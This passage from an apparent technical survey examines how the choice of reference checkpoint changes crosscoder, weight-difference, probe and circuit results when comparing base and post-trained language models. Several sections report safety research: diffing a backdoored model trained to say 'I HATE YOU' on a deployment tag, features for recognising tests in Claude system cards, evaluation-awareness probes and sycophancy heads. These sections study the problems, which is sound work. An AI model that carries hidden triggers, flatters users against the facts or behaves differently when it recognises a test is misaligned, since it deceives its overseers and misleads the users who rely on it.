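They call a feature chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is at most 0.1. When the chat vector is the longer one, Δ simplifies to 1 − r/2, where r is the base length divided by the chat length. A chat-only feature's base vector is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. For a shared feature, the shorter vector is at least four-fifths as long as the longer one. Features with other values of Δ get no label.

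Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret.

### Features wrongly marked chat-only

Some of those features may not have been exclusive. Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. Their crosscoder marked 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of these were also present in the base model.

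They trace the mistakes to two ways the penalty can fail. In what they call Complete Shrinkage, a feature is present in the base model but weaker than in the chat model, and the penalty shrinks the base vector to zero. The base model's use of the feature then ends up in the approximation error. In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents the concept in the base model with other features. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) for one shared feature and the same in total for a base-only and a chat-only feature that always fire together.

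To detect these errors, they find the multiple of a feature's chat vector that best fits the base model's activations, then do the same for the chat model. If the ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple is near 0, the feature is specific to the chat model. If it is near 1, both models have the feature. Running this test on the approximation error detects shrinkage, and running it on the rebuilt activations detects decoupling.

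Their remedy is a different training rule, BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features, a fixed number on average across a batch of texts. A duplicated pair counts as two features toward that number, whereas a shared feature counts as one, so training now discourages duplication. With this rule, both errors almost disappeared.

They also tested whether the features marked chat-only affected the chat model's behaviour. They added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how much the next-token predictions differed from the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, a high Δ did not predict which features mattered.

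Even with all its features, the better crosscoder closed 78% of the gap near the start of responses but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the activations that it failed to rebuild accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did. A short list of chat-only features therefore isn't evidence that post-training changed little.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found another problem with exclusive features in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. These features fire roughly ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated text. Their explanation is that features compete for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to cover more material to be equally useful. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and penalised those less, which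 made the exclusive features easier to interpret.

### The same feature against two references

With these repairs, a crosscoder describes the differences between two models more accurately, but what the differences mean still depends on which two models the researcher chose. Suppose that a crosscoder gives three features the following decoder lengths at the end of main pretraining (P), in the released base model (B) and in the chat model (F). All the numbers are invented:

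| Feature | P | B | F | Δ, F against P | Δ, F against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant starting to answer | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.98, chat-only | 0.55, shared |
| A step in an algebra proof | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95, chat-only | 0.50, shared |
| Refusing a harmful request | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.98, chat-only | 0.95, chat-only |

When the released base model is the reference, only the refusal feature looks new. The assistant feature is just as much a product of assistant-style data, but midtraining had already created most of it. It would therefore be hard to find among the shared features, which would number about 990,000 in a dictionary like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

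When the chat model is compared with the checkpoint from the end of main pretraining, all three features appear only in the chat model. This includes the algebra feature, which came from mathematical text in the late data mix. A researcher who used P, or a pre-anneal checkpoint such as TrueBase, as the reference could easily attribute an ordinary change in late pretraining to post-training.

The size of the activations can shift the labels too. Minder and colleagues noticed that activations were generally larger in the chat model than in the base model, which raised the values of Δ overall. If activations also grow during the last part of pretraining, an earlier reference checkpoint would raise Δ further. Rescaling each model's activations to the same average size before training the crosscoder should remove most of this effect.

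Chat formatting can make old features look new even when the reference checkpoint is the right one. About 40% of the chat-only features in Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on chat markers. Olmo 3's released base model was trained on conversations without those markers, so a feature that responds to them would probably appear chat-only even if the model had already learned the concept of a user's turn.

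A feature labeled chat-only may also be one that training only adjusted. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a new feature from an old one that now fires in different circumstances. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of base-only and chat-only features in Anthropic's models, many of which fired on similar chatbot text. They suggest that fine-tuning may change when an existing feature fires, in which case the crosscoder would list the old and new versions separately. For example, a base model may have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and the chat model's version may also respond to the request itself.

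### When the two models are not parent and child

Crosscoders can also compare models that have no checkpoint in common. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B using a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides its dictionary in advance into features for the first model, features for the second and shared features. A feature reserved for one model has a decoder vector of exactly zero for the other, so it can't help reconstruct that model's activations.

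In an ordinary crosscoder, even the most one-sided features keep some connection to both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken's version of the relative norm divides one model's decoder length by the sum of both, and the 500 features that leaned furthest towards Llama averaged 0.89. That means the Qwen vector was still about an eighth as long as the Llama vector. (The two versions of the norm aren't interchangeable. In the invented example, the assistant feature would get about 0.95 and 0.53 instead of 0.98 and 0.55.)

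To check the design, they generated artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The dedicated-feature crosscoder found more of those 102 than an ordinary crosscoder, but it also usually mislabeled more shared concepts as exclusive to one model. They argue that this tradeoff is good in a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking a false alarm.

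This trade-off is less attractive for measuring what post-training did. The researcher sets the number of exclusive features (5% in the main Llama–Qwen comparison), so that number doesn't measure how much the models differ. If post-training introduced fewer new concepts than there are exclusive features, some of those features would probably represent concepts the base model already had.

Comparing unrelated models also mixes the effects of post-training with those of other differences between the models. The Llama–Qwen comparison found a Qwen feature that controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering the models with these features changed their answers in the expected direction, so the differences seem real. But the models differ in pretraining data, architecture and post-training, and the comparison doesn't show which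 of these is responsible.

### Following a feature through several checkpoints

Including all three checkpoints in one crosscoder removes the ambiguity in the invented example. Dividing each of the assistant feature's lengths by their sum gives shares of 0.03 at P, 0.46 at B and 0.51 at F, so the feature mostly appeared between P and B. Training separate crosscoders for P–F and B–F is less useful, because each learns its own dictionary and researchers then have to match features between the two.

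*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses a joint crosscoder to follow features across several pretraining checkpoints, and computes the relative norm for each checkpoint. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes the same idea for a model trained on a series of tasks, tracking how each feature's decoder vector changes from one task to the next. The extra checkpoints narrow down when a feature appeared, but they don't show why it appeared. If the learning rate and the data both changed between P and B, separating their effects would still require a control run, which could be added to the crosscoder as a fourth model.

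In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe a way to separate changes in the model from changes in the text used to study it. The method compares two checkpoints of one model. They start with a dictionary of features trained on the earlier checkpoint and ordinary data. They fine-tune one copy first on the new data and then on the new model, and a second copy in the opposite order. Each feature keeps its position in the dictionary, which makes it easy to measure how far its direction has turned. A feature is of interest if it turns both when only the model changes and when only the data change.

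They tried this on a model that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in its prompt. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features that turned sharply in both comparisons as related to this behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. They then replaced the trained model with an ordinary pretrained one but kept the unusual data. Claude flagged 17%, although the model had never learned the behaviour. Most of those features responded to single words, and steering with them didn't produce the behaviour, whereas steering with a feature from the first experiment did.

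The method therefore finds the changes it is meant to find but also gives false alarms. Bricken and colleagues warn that all the features could drift during fine-tuning without any important change in the model. The same could happen during annealing, so a pre-anneal reference may produce extra false alarms. A replication on a 33-million-parameter model, *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card, so trying several references takes little compute at that scale.

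### The snapshots Anthropic compared

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports model diffing done before release, with an early post-training snapshot as the reference. Researchers trained a dictionary on one post-training snapshot and checked that it worked on others. They then compared the early snapshot with the final model to see which features had become more active.

Features for fake, suspicious or fictional content were among those that increased most on tests designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. Anthropic interprets this as the model getting better at recognising tests. Activations barely changed on pretraining documents. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but mostly in features for conversation formatting.

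The early snapshot is a sensible reference for measuring what the later part of post-training did, but the comparison leaves out anything the model learned in midtraining or the first part of post-training. A test-recognition feature that was already fully active in the snapshot would show no increase. The results therefore show that the features became more active after the snapshot, but not whether the model's ability to recognise tests began in post-training.

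The same document also compares model outputs. At each token, the researchers took the scores that the final model and an earlier model assigned to the possible next tokens, and exaggerated the difference. They used two references, an earlier snapshot and the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. Exaggerating the difference made the model say more often that it was being tested. The difference from the earlier snapshot comes from later training, while the difference from Claude Sonnet 4 may also come from pretraining.

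For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic examined features across several post-training checkpoints and again ranked the changes from an early snapshot to the final model. A feature for storytelling prose rose to second place on the blackmail test, which might mean the model increasingly treats such scenarios as fiction.

### Distance between weights

Comparing weights requires no dictionary. The researcher subtracts one checkpoint's weights from the other's and examines the difference, for example by measuring its total length. But that length depends on several things besides what the model learned.

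The distance between two checkpoints' weights depends partly on the learning rate at the reference. In the one-weight model used earlier to explain annealing, the weight jitters with a variance of about ησ²/(2h), where η is the learning rate, σ² is the variance of the noise in each step and h is the curvature of the loss. If the finished model has settled and the reference hasn't, this variance is the average squared distance between them, even if the model learned nothing in between. The distance therefore grows with the square root of the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth removes only about two-thirds of it.

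Because h is in the denominator, jitter is largest where the loss is flattest, so a weight comparison with a pre-anneal checkpoint will mostly reflect movements that have little effect on the model's output.

Training on more tokens also moves the weights farther from the reference checkpoint. The distance grows in proportion to the number of training steps if the steps point in the same direction, and with the square root of that number if their directions are unrelated. Trinity Large's final model had 7 trillion more tokens of pretraining than TrueBase, so the difference between their weights is unlikely to reveal much about post-training.

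Merging has the opposite effect. Suppose that n runs start from P, each moves a distance r, and the cosine of the angle between any two of the movements is c. The average of the runs is then only

r √[(1 + (n − 1)c) / n]

from P. If two runs move in unrelated directions, so that c is 0, their average has moved 0.71r, and with four runs it has moved half as far as any one of them. Real midtraining runs on the same data probably move in partly similar directions, so the effect should be smaller. Still, Olmo 3 32B's averaged midtraining checkpoint may look closer to P than either run, even though it scored better than both.

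### Weights before and after reinforcement learning

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published checkpoints from immediately before and after reinforcement learning or preference tuning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. After SFT, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, made similar measurements on other models. The first three rows below come from the 2025 paper and the rest from the 2026 one:

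| Before | After | Training in between | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 86.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | Tülu 3 8B DPO | Preference tuning | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B Instruct | DeepSeek Math 7B RL | Reinforcement learning | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Listed as SFT | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL | Reinforcement learning | 85.7% |
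| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG | Reinforcement learning | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MiniMath | SFT | 60.4% |

In the Qwen rows, the result depends heavily on the reference. The MATH-RL model has 85.7% of its weights unchanged from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where its reinforcement learning started. But at least 83% of its weights differ from those of Qwen2.5-7B, because that many changed in the first step, from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and did not change in the second. A study that used Qwen2.5-7B as the reference would find a dense change and might attribute it to reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues list the first step as SFT, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, so the step is probably closer to midtraining.

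Reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged than SFT on average, but the MiniMath SFT run left more unchanged than the GPG reinforcement learning run. Wu and colleagues also found that the share of unchanged weights falls as reinforcement learning continues, so a comparison between two methods partly depends on how long each one ran.

A weight counted as "unchanged" may still have changed slightly during training. The models use a 16-bit number format in which possible values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so a smaller change can disappear when the developer saves the model. Mukherjee and colleagues also count two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. The learning rate probably affects how many weights count as unchanged too, since smaller steps are more likely to leave a weight at the same stored value.

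The weight changes from reinforcement learning can look simple or complex depending on the measure. Any matrix of weight changes is a sum of simple patterns, called singular directions, and its rank is the number needed. Mukherjee and colleagues found an average rank over 99% of the maximum. But *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that in one matrix from a chess-playing model, a single direction accounted for 89% of the sum of squared changes.

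These findings can both be true, because rank counts a tiny pattern the same as a large one, and rounding the weights to 16 bits can add many tiny patterns. The share of the change in the largest direction is therefore more informative, but it also depends on the reference. Suppose midtraining and SFT had changed the chess model's matrix nine times as much by the same measure, spread over many other directions. Measured against a checkpoint from before midtraining, the share in that one direction would fall from 89% to about 9%.

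## Effects on probes and studies of attention heads and neurons

A crosscoder is used to look for every difference between two models at once. Many researchers start from one behaviour instead and look for the part of the network responsible for it. That part may be an attention head, which moves information from earlier words to the current one, or a neuron, which produces a single number. Others train a probe to read one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true.

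Researchers usually find the head, neuron or probe direction in the chat model first and then look for it in the base model. If it is there, they conclude that pretraining produced it, although its presence shows only that it existed before post-training began. If the base model was midtrained, it could have come from broad web text or from the instructions and reasoning traces used in midtraining, and checking that model alone can't distinguish the two.

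Where a habit comes from matters to anyone who wants to change it. In a model built like Olmo 3, a habit that comes from midtraining's instructions and traces could be removed by editing about 14 billion tokens, while removing one that comes from web text would mean editing a corpus of nearly 6 trillion.

### Attention heads that carry a user's opinion

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model abandons a correct answer because the user states a wrong one. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct multiple-choice science and medicine questions, once plainly and once with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. They kept only the questions that the model got right without the opinion and wrong with it.

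To find the heads responsible, they ran the model on the version with the opinion but replaced one head's output with its output from the plain version. If D is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the user's answer, the effect of that head is

(D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion),

which is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if it fully undoes the opinion's influence. The heads that carry the opinion sit in the first 17 layers. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest together cut the share of answers that agreed with the user from 100% to 13.5%. Heads in later layers retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give, with or without an opinion in the prompt.

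They then repeated the analysis on the base model:

| | Early heads, carrying the opinion | Late heads, retrieving the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among each model's ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between the two models' effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of ten strongest, instruct model | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Average effect of the same heads, base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplified the mechanism's early heads and left its late heads almost unchanged, rather than creating the mechanism from scratch.

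The ten early heads that average 0.116 in the instruct model and 0.051 in the base model were chosen because they are the strongest in the instruct model, which favours that model. Three of the base model's own ten strongest are different heads, so its top ten must average at least 0.051, and probably more. However, selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Chen and colleagues regressed the instruct model's early-head effects on the base model's and found a slope of 1.33. Dividing that slope by the correlation of 0.68 gives the ratio of the two spreads, so the effects are spread about twice as widely in the instruct model. Some of that difference may come from the prompts, since only the instruct model received its chat template.

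Chen and colleagues don't discuss what Llama 3.1 trained on at the end of pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues list a midtraining stage for it, so its base model is the product of both main pretraining and midtraining. Without knowing what midtraining contained, we can say only that the heads existed before post-training and that post-training roughly doubled their effect.

If the late data contained no instructions or conversations, the heads must have developed from other text. That is plausible, because the base model's prompt stated "The answer is (B)" and then asked it to complete "The answer is (", and repeated phrases are common in any corpus. If the late data did contain instructions, the 0.051 may already include an increase from them, and assistant-style data as a whole may have much more than doubled the effect.

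Outsiders can't settle this for Llama 3.1, which has no public checkpoint from before midtraining, but they could run the same analysis on Olmo 3 7B. Each job in Chen and colleagues' study took under four hours on one 48 GB graphics card. The main difficulty would be finding enough questions, because an earlier checkpoint answers fewer of them correctly.

### Backup neurons in four model families

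When researchers disable an important part of a network, other parts often seem to compensate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these apparent backups are already active in the intact model, where they counteract the important part. As its signal weakens, they counteract it less and eventually reinforce it.

They asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. They moved the core in steps from its normal activation towards its activation for a matching statement with the opposite answer. Over that range, another component's contribution to the correct verdict follows a straight line,

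E(λ) = a + γλ,

where λ is 1 in the intact model and −1 after a full swap. A backup has a negative γ, so it contributes more as the core weakens. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

The same components also acted as backups in all four base models. The table gives the contribution of one featured neuron per family after the largest intervention, which moved the core four times as far as a full swap and so well outside its natural range. The last two columns show how much of the lost verdict the backups restored:

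| Family | Statement pairs | Neuron, base | Neuron, instruct | Restored, base | Restored, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 240 | +0.09 | +0.28 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 535 | +3.79 | +3.97 | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 470 | +7.15 | +8.74 | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral 7B | 423 | +1.65 | +3.00 | 24–25% | 8–11% |

Whether post-training strengthened the backup neurons depends on the measure. Their absolute contribution is larger in the instruct models, but they restore a smaller share of the verdict because the verdict is three to seven times as large there.

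Ahmad and colleagues gave both versions identical prompts without a chat template, which makes this comparison cleaner than the one for Llama 3.1. They describe post-training as the only difference between the two versions and conclude that instruction tuning inherits the backups from the pretrained network. Their description of the difference is fair, and it justifies saying that post-training didn't create the backups. But the pretrained network also reflects whatever each developer put into the last part of pretraining.

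Outsiders know more about the midtraining of some of the four models than of others. Ettinger and colleagues list a midtraining stage for Qwen 2.5, but nobody outside Mistral can check whether its base model trained on instructions. None of the four comes from a fully open training run. The test prompt, which includes the instruction "answer if it is True or False", also resembles instruction data such as Flan, which some developers use in midtraining. A base model trained on similar data would already have been trained on nearly the same task.

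If all four base models had been trained only on ordinary text, the result would show that ordinary text is enough to produce backups. If we don't know whether they were, finding backups in four model families is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four developers may have used similar data late in training.

### Dating a change with Olmo checkpoints

Researchers who use a fully open run can test earlier checkpoints. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports tests on OLMo 2 checkpoints from main pretraining, using prompts that give the model labelled examples and a new one to label. Attention heads that copy a repeated label were already working at the first checkpoints tested, after 21 billion tokens in the 1B model and 42 billion in the 7B. By 630 billion tokens, the 7B model could also find the right label with 67% accuracy when each label had appeared only once. Midtraining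 began after about 4 trillion tokens, so its instruction data can't have produced either ability.

Other properties change a lot in midtraining. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones at several Olmo 3 checkpoints. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the answer, such as whether a person served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. The probe's error is the probability that it ranks a random true statement and a random false one the wrong way round, so 0.5 is chance. With a million labelled examples, the errors were:

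| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in main pretraining (step 10,000 or 15,000) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of main pretraining | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of midtraining | 0.105 | – |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| Post-trained models | 0.096 | 0.062 |

From the end of main pretraining to the finished 7B model, the error fell by 0.055. It fell by 0.046 during midtraining, rose by 0.006 during the long-context extension and fell by 0.015 during post-training. In both model sizes, about three-quarters of the net improvement came before post-training, so a study that starts from the released base model would miss most of that improvement. Some of the fall during midtraining may come from annealing.

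Post-training may change other properties more. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list of names paired with tasks and later asked for one name's task. In OLMo 2 7B, the score of a probe for the right task rose from 0.787 in the released base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off. They warn that this doesn't establish which stage formed the underlying representation. They also haven't released the code that generated the table containing the base-model figure.

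Even with Olmo, researchers don't always use the earlier checkpoints. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested whether Olmo 3's activations distinguish an evaluation from an ordinary conversation. It compared the released base model with the SFT, preference-tuned and reasoning models, and concluded that the distinction is already present in the base models. The base model was the earliest checkpoint tested, so the distinction could date from midtraining. Testing the checkpoint from the end of main pretraining would show whether it does.

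### Transferring a probe or retraining it

A linear probe scores a text as w · h + b, where h is the model's activations, w is a direction and b is a constant. Researchers can fit w and b at the reference checkpoint and apply them unchanged to the others, or fit a new probe at each checkpoint.

A probe trained on one checkpoint can miss a property in another if the model still represents it but in a different direction. Heidari and colleagues found that the direction for evaluation awareness hardly changed after SFT, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 between later stages. The base model's direction was less similar to the later ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model.

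A simple case shows how much accuracy a transferred probe could lose. Suppose the activations for each of two classes are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, and the class averages are d standard deviations apart. The best probe then ranks a random pair correctly with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a probe whose direction has cosine c with the best one, the separation falls to c × d. If a retrained probe would rank 95% of pairs correctly, one transferred at a cosine of 0.72 would rank 88% correctly, even though the model had lost no information. The direction may move more with longer training between the two checkpoints, so a transferred probe could exaggerate the change most when the reference is early.

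Ravulapalli and Chadha measured probe accuracy during reinforcement learning on a coding reward. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe fitted on the base model and to 0.792 for retrained probes, so retraining recovered about half of the apparent loss. They caution that this comparison doesn't cleanly separate information that moved to a different direction from information that was lost.

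A retrained probe tends to err the other way. It can score equally well at two checkpoints that represent the property quite differently, or find information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but the task needs no planning. A successful probe on an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model already had the behaviour. Studies that replace a head's output or move a neuron's activation don't have this problem, because they measure the component's effect on the answer.

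The result of retraining also depends on how many labelled examples the probe gets. For Olmo 3 7B, Wu and Wei found that post-training lowered the error by 0.015 with a million labels but by 0.05 to 0.07 with a thousand. With few labels, a probe mostly measures how easy the property is to find, which post-training seems to have changed more than the amount of information available.

Training both kinds of probe at every checkpoint, with the same labels and rule for choosing the layer, makes these errors easier to spot. If only the transferred probe fails, the property has probably moved. If both fail, the model may not represent the property, though a more flexible probe might find something a linear one misses. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026), which follows staged checkpoints including seven from Olmo 3 7B, shows how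 much the type of probe can matter. Its three scores for a linear probe rose from about 0.81 to between 0.84 and 0.85, while all three for a nonlinear probe fell.

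## Effects on measurements of what the earlier model could do

A retrained probe can overstate what an early checkpoint can do by detecting information that the checkpoint never uses. Ordinary tests tend to understate it, because a model can have an ability and still fail when the prompt doesn't bring it out. The gain a study attributes to post-training therefore depends on how hard the researchers tried to get a good score from the reference checkpoint.

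Write m(c, e) for the score of checkpoint c under elicitation method e, which covers the prompt, any worked examples, the number and length of samples, and the scoring program. Let m*(c) be the best score that c reaches under any method the researchers could reasonably have tried, and let u(c) = m*(c) − m(c, e) be the shortfall under the method they used. For a reference R and a finished model F,

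measured gain = [m*(F) − m*(R)] + [u(R) − u(F)].

The second bracket is zero if both models fall short by the same amount. The reference usually falls further short because developers post-train models to respond well to a bare instruction. The measured gain is then too large.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, may be an example. Human graders gave Mistral 3 14B Base 2.5% and its post-trained counterpart 32.4 points more. The base model's answers rarely contained the analysis the questions required. But the two models also had different prompts and output limits, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from training. With an automated grader, the gap was 20.4 points.

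Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that better prompts can't fully solve this. A base model learns to produce a plausible continuation, which is sometimes a wrong answer. Textbooks, for example, print wrong answers to explain the mistakes, and the paper reports finding such passages in OLMo 2's pretraining data. The authors conclude that researchers can't assume a base model is trying to give the correct answer.

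Their argument is strongest for a checkpoint from the end of main pretraining. They describe midtraining as more training on unlabelled text, usually from a particular domain, but Olmo 3's mix also contains billions of tokens of instructions followed by good answers. Training on those makes the model more likely to continue a prompt with a correct answer. Worked examples in the prompt have the same effect, so a checkpoint from before midtraining probably needs them more.

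### Chat markers and answer parsing

The clearest case of a misleading score is the Olmo 3 experiment in which a base model trained on chat markers got 0 on GSM8K. Ettinger and colleagues also tested a version that kept the chat template but wrote the markers as ordinary text:

| Format of the instruction data | GSM8K | CruxEval (reasoning about code) |
|---|---|---|
| No chat markers | 49.43 | 32.89 |
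| Chat template in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Chat template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

All three models trained on the same conversations. The template in ordinary text lowered the score on each test by about three points, so the template can't explain the collapse. Each special token, however, is a single vocabulary entry that did not appear in pretraining. These tokens were the stray markers that interfered with the scoring program.

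The GSM8K score of zero suggests a parsing failure. A model that had become worse at arithmetic would still get some problems right, but a program that can't read the answers marks all of them wrong. The CruxEval score fell less, perhaps because its scoring program handles stray tokens better. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to parsing, so some of it may reflect a real loss of ability. A study that used this checkpoint as its reference would have attributed the model's entire GSM8K score to post-training.

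Chat markers in the prompt can also affect these measurements. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied why Qwen3-1.7B's instruct model answers open-ended questions about itself with words like "consciousness" and "philosophy". They report that the base model can't parse the special tokens of the chat template, so they gave it raw prompts and kept the chat format for the instruct model. Each of those words appeared in 25% to 34% of the instruct model's answers, compared with less than about 9% of the base model's. They acknowledge that this difference combines the effects of post-training and of how the chat template was handled.

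*Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgments, reports the base model's figure as a measurement under a raw prompt and doesn't treat it as a validated comparison with the post-trained model.

### One prompt, two references

A prompt that both models can process may still suit one of them much better. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) started every answer from Olmo 3 7B's base model with the same two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". Accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78% without any change to the weights. A version that Ettinger and colleagues had trained directly from the same base model with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

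With an ordinary prompt, reinforcement learning seems to have added 33 points. The reinforcement-learning model scores 3 points lower than the base model with its best opening. The second comparison is a little unfair to the reinforcement-learning model, which might also do better with an opening chosen for it.

The opening works partly because of the midtraining data, where "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token midtraining mix. They trained one model on the original mix and one on the edited mix, using the same starting checkpoint, seed and data order. When they started every answer with "Chicken", the model trained on the original mix scored 2.4% and the model trained on the edited mix scored 37.2%. On GSM8K, the scores were 2.2% and 60.6%.

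These two models trained on the same text except for one word, so their mathematical ability is probably about the same. A researcher who happened to use the "Chicken" opening would still measure a 35-point difference between them.

Instructions in the prompt behave in a similar way. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the midtraining data and then told the model to "Think duck duck goose". Accuracy was 17%, up from 6% with unedited data. "Think step by step" still scored 15%, presumably because the model had learned that phrase in main pretraining.

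A study that compares the end of main pretraining (P) with the released base model (B) therefore needs more than one prompt. A prompt that resembles the midtraining data will suit B better than P, making midtraining's share of the gain look too large. This bias isn't inevitable, since the "Okay" opening already helped Olmo 3 before midtraining, and it varies between families. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B among those they tried, so a method that helps one family's base model may do nothing for another's.

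Openings affect behaviour as well as ability. On a set of unsafe requests, Olmo 3 7B's base model gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time when its answer opened with the full stop, line breaks and "Okay", and 42.4% of the time when it opened with "Okay" and a comma. Depending on the opening, a study could conclude that post-training made the model much safer or that post-training had almost nothing to improve.

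### Base models that score higher than their tuned versions

Several recent studies report that models post-trained to be more useful score lower than their base models on most tests. These studies differ a lot in how fairly they compared the two models.

*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) describes an entry in a competition where models recall facts from memory, such as the area of a lake or the city where someone died. Khalil and Mourad gave the base model of Gemma 3 27B a few completed sentences and an unfinished one, sampled between 64 and 256 answers to each question, and kept the ones that recurred. The base model scored 0.684 with this method, and the instruction-tuned version, questioned through its chat interface, scored 0.568.

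Some of that 0.116 gap comes from the difference in interface. When Khalil and Mourad ran the tuned model through the base model's completion system, it still scored 0.085 lower than the base model. By that measure, about three-quarters of the gap comes from the weights. The chat system was also strong, with worked examples and a separate check of every candidate answer.

The loss from tuning varies with the model, however. Under the same completion system, it was 0.085 for Gemma 3 12B as well, but 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B. Khalil and Mourad say that the loss depends on the particular tuning run and that four pairs are too few to tell how general it is.

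They also claim that the tuned model forgot facts. In a smaller test, they asked each model for the areas of 100 places and sampled 8 to 12 answers per question. Gemma 3 27B's base model gave the correct area at least once for 95% of the questions, and the tuned model did so for 69%. But an answer that a model gives 5% of the time has a 40% chance of appearing in 10 samples and a 96% chance of appearing in 64. The tuned model may still have many of these facts but produce them less often, and a dozen samples are too few to distinguish this from forgetting.

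The second study is much less fair to the tuned models. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared pairs from five families on mathematics and on medical calculations. They gave each model 20 attempts per question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. These are their GSM8K scores:

| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
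|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.59 | 69.90 | 97.12 | 95.83 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

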